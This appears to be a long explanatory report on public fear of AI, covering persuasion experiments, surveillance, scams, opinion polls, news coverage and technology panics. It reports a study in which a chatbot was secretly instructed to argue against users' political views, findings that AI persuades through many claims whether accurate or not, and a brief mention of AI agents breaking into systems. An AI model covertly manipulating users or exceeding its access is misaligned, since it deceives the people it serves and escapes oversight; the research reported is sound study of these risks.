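Experiments can compare people who talk to a chatbot with similar people who don't, whereas election results can't show what voters would have done without AI. In one experiment, described in PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, a chat of about six minutes moved American voters' preferences by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign ads.

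#### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled people who had strong reasons to win, including prizes of up to £1,000. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The table shows how much each persuader changed participants' ratings, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

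| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

AI won mainly because it wrote more. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

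Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants were very bad at noticing inaccurate ones. This is the most worrying result for anyone who fears false information, because it suggests that inventing facts does little to make a persuader less convincing.

AI also persuaded people to give more money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the 6.6 pence increase achieved by experienced street fundraisers.

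However, most of the effect on opinions wore off. Among people contacted again five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

#### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

People in these experiments agreed to talk about politics for money. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot secretly tries to influence people who are using it for their own purposes.

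Researchers built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice input, and 3,160 registered voters in three US states used it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a version with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever there was a natural opening in a conversation. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them finished with a single openly persuasive conversation about the same policy.

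The hidden campaign moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points. The hidden campaign did have an effect on a broader measure of attitudes, but it was about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

One reason is that the chatbot seldom mentioned basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The mentions were also short, at a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Even so, users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

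The comparison probably exaggerates how much weaker hidden persuasion is. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but many people in the hidden campaign had last seen its message days or weeks earlier. Since Hackenburg and colleagues found that most persuasion fades, some of the 21 points would presumably have faded too. The hidden campaign had about three times its average effect on people who had an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours, though the researchers warn against treating this difference as causal.

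The two studies are compatible because the effect on a whole population depends on reach as well as persuasiveness:

total shift = share of people reached × average shift among them

If an open conversation moves opinion by 21 points but only 1% of voters have one, the total shift is 0.01 × 21, or about 0.2 points. That could decide only a very close election. In late September 2026, elections and voting came up in about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude, so reach seems to be the main limit for now. Reach could grow if more people start asking chatbots how to vote. A company could also train its model to persuade, which Velez and colleagues did not test.

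### Surveillance

Governments already use AI to pick individuals out of a crowd. In China, police arrested a man after facial recognition identified him in a full stadium. Travis M. gave participants this case as an example of authoritarian control. In Moscow in 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the underground with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester, and police found and arrested him days later. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights, including by using facial recognition against a peaceful protester.

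The most extensive surveillance system that outsiders have described is in the Chinese region of Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch, in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), analysed an app that police there used to collect information about residents. The system behind the app flagged people for investigation based on signs such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door.

Employers also use AI to monitor staff. In 2021 Amazon began fitting US delivery vans with cameras whose software detects unsafe driving, such as looking away from the road. In 2024 the UK's data protection regulator ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scans to check the attendance of more than 2,000 workers at 38 leisure centres.

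Whether surveillance is misuse depends on its purpose, since people can use the same camera to find a protester or a kidnapper. Amazon says its van cameras are for safety. A driver may believe this and still dislike being watched for ten hours a day.

#### From cameras to a universal score

A universal social score would require a government to do four things:

1. collect data on everyone's behaviour
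2. link the records of police, banks, employers and other organisations
3. turn those records into one number for each person
4. let that number decide who gets a job, a loan or a train ticket

Xinjiang shows that a government can achieve much of the first two in one region. China's national "social credit" system consists mostly of separate blacklists and business records, though it sounds like all four. People who ignore a court judgment, for example, may be unable to buy a plane ticket. There is no single national score for every citizen, but some cities have tried points schemes, including Rongcheng, where residents started with 1,000 points.

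A country that had linked the records would face few technical obstacles to calculating a social score, so the main barriers are legal and political. The European Union's AI Act has banned social scoring since February 2025. It also bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

In a VCIOM telephone poll of 1,600 Russian adults, reported by TASS, respondents thought companies were more likely than state agencies to collect too much data. VCIOM's index of how likely people think each threat is runs from −100 to 100. AI that judges people by their behaviour and emotions scored 23, compared with 51 for data leaks and 41 for fake news.

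### Why people worry about misuse but seldom post about it

Misuse of AI worries many people because it resembles things that have already happened to them or someone they know. VCIOM's researchers described data theft as a "tangible and palpable personal risk", while a rise of the machines seemed distant. People can fear scams without any theory about what AI will become, as long as they believe that some people are dishonest.

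Yet malicious use was not among the leading themes that HSE and ROMIR found in Russian posts and articles about technology. The label may partly explain this, since few people would call a fraudulent phone call "malicious use of technology". The researchers' search could also miss posts that don't mention technology.

The malicious use category also overlaps with others. The researchers' survey had separate scenarios for bank fraud, data theft, surveillance and loss of trust in information. If they sorted posts in a similar way, few would be left to count as malicious use. So a low count isn't evidence that Russians ignore the harm.

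Many victims are also ashamed of having fallen for a scam and may not report it. Those who do may not mention AI because they don't realise it was involved.

### What AI adds to old crimes

Fraud, propaganda and spying are much older than AI. In 2014, false reports of an explosion at a chemical plant in Louisiana spread online without chatbots, and the FBI notes that people have manipulated audio and video for decades. AI can make an old crime cheaper, larger or easier to commit, though people can reasonably object that it gets blamed for ordinary human dishonesty.

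Cost can determine whether a scam is worth attempting. A scammer's average profit per conversation is

chance of success × money taken − cost of the conversation

If one scam conversation in 1,000 succeeds and brings in $2,000, the average conversation brings in $2. If each conversation costs $5 in wages, the scammer loses $3 on average and gives up. If AI reduces the cost to 5 cents, the scammer makes $1.95 on average and has a reason to contact millions of people. Cheap AI could therefore lead criminals to target people they used to ignore for having too little to steal.

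AI saves criminals less money where they already pay almost nothing for labour. According to the FBI, criminal groups in Southeast Asia run many cryptocurrency investment scams using the forced labour of trafficked people. Even with a perfect AI imitation of a chief executive, a scammer still needs a bank account that can receive millions without raising suspicion.

Scale matters most for surveillance. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and at least 170,000 informers in a country of 16 million, roughly one watcher for every 60 people. Few governments could afford that, and even then people couldn't read every message. Software can at least sort messages and flag some for an officer to read. But the number of mistakes also grows with scale. A system that wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000 would produce 10,000 false suspects if it scanned 10 million people.

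AI reduces the skill needed to deceive people. Fraudsters once had to write fluent English or find someone who could mimic a voice, and now they can use software. AI may reduce the skill needed for persuasion even more, since it outperformed debaters who averaged nearly nine years of competitive experience.

### How far the evidence goes

| Fear | Evidence | Extrapolation | Speculation |
|---|---|---|---|
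| AI-assisted scams | Victims report large losses, and prosecutors describe AI imitations of executives | Cheaper tools will bring more scams and new kinds of victim | People will no longer be able to trust any call or message |
| AI-made false information | Fakes are common, and some reach readers through real news outlets | More people will believe them as quality improves | Most people will stop believing genuine recordings |
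| AI that manipulates voters | Open conversations change opinions, though most of the effect fades | Chatbots will reach more voters as people ask them about politics | A company secretly decides a national election |
| AI surveillance | Police have used it to find protesters, and employers use it to monitor staff | More governments and workplaces will adopt it | A universal score will decide how every citizen can live |

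## Who is more afraid, and what changes the level of fear

Americans are more worried about AI than they were in 2021, but the national level of concern has hardly changed since 2023. Since then, young adults and liberals have become much more concerned, while concern in some other groups has stayed the same or fallen. Experiments show that news headlines can make people rate AI as more dangerous, at least for a few minutes. The effects of films, company warnings, personal use and distrust are harder to establish, because most of the evidence is correlation or opinion.

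### The same questions, year after year

Comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare because most surveys are snapshots, as Our World in Data points out. One exception comes from Pew Research Center, which has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The table shows the percentage who said it did.

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
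|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Almost all of the national increase came between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, is a likely cause, but these figures can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the news about it.

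Overall concern has been flat since 2023, but it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. The gap between the youngest and oldest groups shrank from 19 points to 4.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a report on surveys with Bentley University, shows a different national trend. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. A journalist could therefore report a sharp rise since 2025 or no change since 2023.

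Gallup asked people to judge AI's effects rather than describe their feelings about it, which may explain why Pew's figures have no such dip. In 2026, 52% chose Gallup's middle answer, that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. But both pollsters found that young adults have become more negative about AI. In Gallup's surveys, the share of under-30s who see more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Because the two pollsters asked different questions, the wording of one is unlikely to explain both increases.

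### Politics and sex

In 2023, liberal and conservative Americans were about equally likely to be concerned about AI ending humanity, at 42% and 45% according to YouGov. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives. Americans are similarly divided by party over AI's risks in general. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called those risks very serious.

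It isn't clear when the gap opened. Clearer Thinking found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern in October 2025, so most of the change may have come later. But a sample of 403 people can easily miss a moderate difference, and the measure of overall concern covered 16 worries, only one of which was superintelligence.

The same study found that women were slightly more concerned than men. Even so, its statistical model explained only 8% of the variance in concern, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. Someone who used the model to guess each person's score would make errors that were typically

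1 − √(1 − 0.08) ≈ 4%

smaller than those of someone who gave everybody the average. Knowing that a stranger is a woman of 60 therefore says very little about how worried she is.

### Differences between countries

The AI Index 2026 from Stanford HAI includes an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in March and April 2025. Across these countries, 52% said that products using AI made them nervous. People in North America and Europe tended to be more nervous and less excited. People in China and Indonesia were the most excited, and fewer than half were nervous.

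But nervousness and excitement about AI can rise together. Worldwide, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% to 59% in a year when nervousness also rose slightly. Nervousness increased most in India, by 14 points, yet excitement there still grew by 2 points. Someone who has just started using AI at work may have new reasons to feel both.

Some of the differences between countries may come from who was sampled. Stanford HAI warns, about another survey in the same chapter, that online polls in emerging economies can overrepresent young, urban and educated people. An online poll in India, for example, may not reflect what farmers think.

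#### A Russian copy of Pew's questions

The pollster VCIOM asked Russians the same questions Pew had asked Americans, so the wording differed only in translation. TASS's *Russians more optimistic about artificial intelligence than Americans, poll shows* reports that the use of AI in daily life worries 25% of Russians and 50% of Americans.

"Worries" is a loose description of the answer "more concerned than excited". Another 47% of Russians said they felt both about equally, compared with 38% of Americans in Pew's 2025 survey. In total, 72% of Russians and 88% of Americans were at least as concerned as excited. Americans are more concerned on either measure, but the gap is much smaller when both answers are counted.

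The Russian state owns both VCIOM and the news agency TASS. In 2003, the government put its own officials on VCIOM's board, and the director, Yuri Levada, left with the staff to set up an independent centre. The government has had a national strategy for promoting AI since 2019, so a finding that Russians are optimistic about AI suits the government. Some respondents may also hesitate to criticise an official policy to a state pollster.

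This is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, but it doesn't show that anyone distorted the results. On several specific questions, Russians were as wary as Americans. About six in ten people in each country opposed using AI in government decisions, and 73% in each opposed using it in matters of religion. A pollster trying to flatter the government's AI policy would probably not have publicised the opposition to AI in government decisions.

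### Films and novels

Many experts blame science fiction for the public's fears. Some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that popular stories polarise opinion about AI and distract people from what it can currently do. These opinions are informed, but they are guesses about what other people think.

Evidence from public mentions of films is mixed on whether they contribute to fear of AI. In the British survey described earlier, hardly anyone mentioned a film when asked to explain AI. Fast and Horvitz (2016) found in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* that the keyword "science fiction" was most closely associated with AI in *The New York Times* in the early 1990s, well before fear of losing control became common in the newspaper. But the share of AI articles that discussed fiction also grew over time, so films could have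 contributed to the later fear.

To find out whether watching *The Terminator* changes how much people fear AI, researchers would have to choose at random who watches it, show the others a film without robots, and ask both groups about AI immediately and again some months later. Comparing people who have seen it with people who haven't wouldn't be enough, since those who already find killer robots interesting are more likely to watch it. Even the experiment would miss the effect of growing up in a culture where everyone knows the story.

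### Thirty years of news

Fast and Horvitz studied how *The New York Times* wrote about AI from 1986 to 2016. They searched more than 3 million articles and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic or pessimistic it was, and marked which hopes and fears from a list it contained.

Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Coverage of AI grew sharply after 2009, and fear of losing control of it grew even faster. By the end of the period, the share of AI articles expressing this fear was more than three times what it had been in the 1980s. The fear that AI would take jobs also became more common, but the fear that the field was making too little progress peaked in 1988, when companies were failing to deliver machines that could recognise objects or reason like people.

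The main result is based on only 231 mentions of losing control in the whole collection, fewer than eight a year. Fast and Horvitz counted a fear even if only one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express the concern, but requiring two votes would have missed 41% of the paragraphs that did.

To see whether the trend extended beyond one newspaper, they trained a program on the marked paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts. Fear of losing control rose there too between 2010 and 2015. This supports the newspaper finding, but the two trends are not independent because people on Reddit also read and share newspaper articles.

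The study shows that ChatGPT didn't create the fear of uncontrollable AI, because journalists were writing about it more often years earlier. It doesn't show that the articles frightened readers, since journalists may have been reporting worries that scientists and readers already had.

#### What kind of thing people think AI is

In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied the stories people use to make sense of AI. They used software to find recurring themes in 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. They also interviewed 44 people who work with AI, 13 of them twice, in 2021 and 2023.

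People disagree mainly about whether developers design AI systems or abilities simply emerge from vast amounts of data, whether AI is a tool or something more like a coworker, and whether to speed up or slow down its development.

Whether people see AI as a tool or a coworker probably affects which fears make sense to them. Someone who sees it as a tool can worry about the people who use it, but will find a machine revolt absurd. The slave in the Russian survey's scenario makes sense only to someone who thinks of AI as a kind of mind. One of the professionals made the same comparison in 2021, asking sarcastically how well slavery had worked out in the past.

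The interviews also help explain why so many people tell Pew they are equally concerned and excited. A manager called Diana said of a chatbot, "I love it, but it scares me at the same time."

Anthis and colleagues don't claim to have measured what causes fear. Their texts and interviews are all in English, and they found the professionals through LinkedIn events. They do suggest that the same idea, that AI abilities emerge unpredictably, may frighten the public while attracting investors who hope for the next surprise.

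### Do headlines about catastrophe distract people?

Some critics of AI doom stories think the main problem is that they distract people from the risks AI already poses. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. If attention is limited, worrying about extinction leaves people less time to worry about biased software or fake pornography.

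Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this charge in three online experiments with 10,800 people:

- 3,000 Americans in February 2024
- 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May 2024
- 4,800 Americans in June 2024

The researchers recruited everyone through Prolific, balanced the samples for sex and ideology, and let nobody take part twice. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about its present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the quality of the writing would not differ between groups.

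Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows how reading the catastrophe headlines changed the ratings, compared with reading nothing. The p-value, adjusted for the number of comparisons, is the chance of getting a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect.

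| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
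| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual threshold of 0.05, three or four of the 69 tests would appear to find an effect by chance even if none existed.

The headlines made catastrophe seem somewhat more possible. The change of 0.28 points on a five-point scale is 7% of the scale's range, a noticeable effect for a minute or two of reading.

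Six of the last seven changes are positive, though most of those could be chance. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms, all seven should be negative. The one fall, of 0.42 in May, only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger experiment in June used the same scale and found no such fall, so the one in May was most likely chance. People still rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

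The paper's title slightly overstates these results, since Hoes and Gilardi conclude in the text that they found no *consistent* evidence of distraction. They also describe the results as measuring concern, but the ratings in the table are closer to judgments of likelihood and severity.

#### What one set of headlines can settle

The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that reading about extinction immediately makes other harms seem smaller. They can't show the effect of reading such stories for years. The control group had also lived through the publicity about extinction in 2023, so the experiments measured only the effect of five more headlines.

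The main results also come from rating each danger separately, so a person could give several dangers a 9. Newspapers and parliaments, however, have limited space and time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that individual readers could remain just as worried about bias while governments and funders neglected it. To test that, researchers would have to follow budgets, laws and journalists' assignments over several years.

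Critics sometimes argue that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draws attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the *Nature* editorial, the philosopher Huw Price asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. The experiments suggest that most readers can care about both.

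### Warnings from AI companies

Warnings from people who build AI might be especially persuasive, because a company seldom gains by calling its own product dangerous, or unpersuasive, because few people trust the companies. In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

For *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the consultancy Engagious told people that they should worry about catastrophic risks from AI because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

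The result fits YouGov's trend, in which concern about AI ending humanity rose only among liberals. It doesn't prove that the warnings caused the rise, because people who find an argument convincing in a test may not hear it in ordinary life, or may not remember it. Engagious also found that people supported its six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so advocates may be able to win support for such policies without frightening people.

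A warning can also encourage people who want to build AI instead of deterring them. Anthis and colleagues give the example of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued for slowing AI down. Altman has said Yudkowsky played an important part in the decision to start OpenAI.

### Real incidents

News that AI agents broke into real systems in July 2026 does not appear to have made people much more afraid of AI. In September, 53% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, little changed from March.

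That result is weaker evidence of calm than it seems. A break-in at a company that stores AI models has no obvious effect on anyone's daily life, so a person could become much more worried about humanity's future and still give the same answer. YouGov described concerns as "rising quickly" in the headline of its September article.

Even a clear rise in fear wouldn't show that the incidents caused it, because company leaders and researchers were issuing warnings at the same time. A poll already under way when such a story breaks can give better evidence. People interviewed just before and just after the story should be much alike, so a sudden difference in their answers would probably come from the news. This works only if the pollster contacts a random part of the sample each day, because otherwise keen respondents answer first and the two groups may differ for that reason.

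### Does using AI calm people down?

The evidence is mixed on whether people who use AI fear it less. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that personal experience with a new technology reduces the belief that it corrupts the young. Yet in an older YouGov poll, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Working in the technology industry seems to make little difference. In another YouGov survey, 43% of people who had ever worked in the industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans.

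The Quinnipiac University Poll reported in March 2026 that Americans were using AI more while their views of it became more negative. Young adults are the most likely to have tried AI, and their concern has grown the most.

None of these figures shows how using AI affects a person's worry. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people love gadgets, 100 dislike them, and using AI doesn't change how worried anyone is.

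| Group | Use AI | Don't use AI | Share who worry, whether or not they use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gadget lovers | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| 100 gadget haters | 20 | 80 | 60% |

Among the 100 users, 28% worry (16 gadget lovers and 12 gadget haters). Among the 100 non-users, 52% worry (4 gadget lovers and 48 gadget haters). Giving a gadget hater a chatbot would not change how much they worry, but a survey would find users far calmer, and an AI company might wrongly conclude that everyone should try its product.

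Politics could create the same illusion in real surveys. YouGov (2026) found that 28% of very conservative Americans use AI regularly, compared with 18% of very liberal ones. Conservatives are now less worried about AI than liberals, so regular users could look calmer for that reason alone. Age could have had a similar effect a few years ago, when young adults were the most eager users and the least concerned.

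Worry can also affect whether people use AI. Some frightened people avoid it, which makes users look calm. Others may try it to understand what they fear, which could help explain the 63% in YouGov's older poll. A fair test would give a chatbot and some training to a randomly chosen half of a group of non-users, then ask everyone the same questions several months later.

### Distrust of institutions

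People may fear AI less if they expect somebody competent to keep it under control. International figures fit this idea. According to Stanford HAI, 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The share is 76% in Indonesia and 81% in Singapore, and Southeast Asian countries are also among the most optimistic about AI.

The idea fits young Americans too. In Gallup's surveys, the share of under-30s with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026, while the share who thought AI does more harm than good rose.

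But the influence could run the other way, since people who come to dislike AI have a new reason to distrust the companies that sell it. Something else could also cause both. A graduate who can't find work may lose faith in both employers and technology, and people in countries with fast-growing economies may be more optimistic in general.

Republicans are a partial exception to the pattern. Their trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest drop of any political group, though they still trusted businesses the most. Yet conservatives were no more worried about AI ending humanity in 2026 than in 2023. The groups and dates don't match exactly, but if distrust and fear were strongly linked, conservatives' worry should have risen at least somewhat.

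### Is this another technology panic?

People have worried about new technologies for at least 2,400 years. Socrates, in Plato's account, feared that writing would make learners forgetful. In the 18th century, critics warned that novels were addictive and encouraged immoral behaviour. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes a 1941 study in which the paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films.

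Orben divides such panics into four stages:

1. A new technology spreads, and people begin to worry about its effects, usually on children.
2. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers.
3. Scientists start almost from nothing, because they treat each technology as unlike any before it.
4. The research comes too late to guide policy, and a newer technology starts the cycle again.

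*When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) similarly suggests that some of today's worries about AI may fade as people get used to it, as happened with privacy fears about portable cameras and, more recently, drones.

The panic theory predicts that people who grow up with a technology will be the calmest about it. Pew's figures fit that prediction through 2024, when adults under 30 were the least concerned group, but by 2026 they were more concerned than people aged 30 to 64. The prediction could still come true for today's children. AI is also unusual compared with technologies such as radio, because some of its most prominent critics build it.

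A more basic problem with using past panics to dismiss a present fear is that lists of panics usually consist of alarms that now seem funny, which makes alarms in general look false. A fairer list would include leaded petrol, which the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned in 1925 would slowly poison the public. He was right, and the last country stopped selling it for cars only in 2021.

The harm from a technology may continue after people stop worrying about it. Few people are now alarmed that cars exist, but road accidents still kill more than a million people a year. Socrates may also have been right that writing weakens memory, but people decided that books were worth it.

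Past false alarms can still inform a first estimate. If 19 of the last 20 alarms about technology had been false, it would be reasonable to start by assuming the next one is probably false, then revise that using evidence about the technology in question. But Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

Orben criticizes researchers for answering new fears too slowly and learning too little from one technology to the next, but she doesn't argue that people should ignore those fears.
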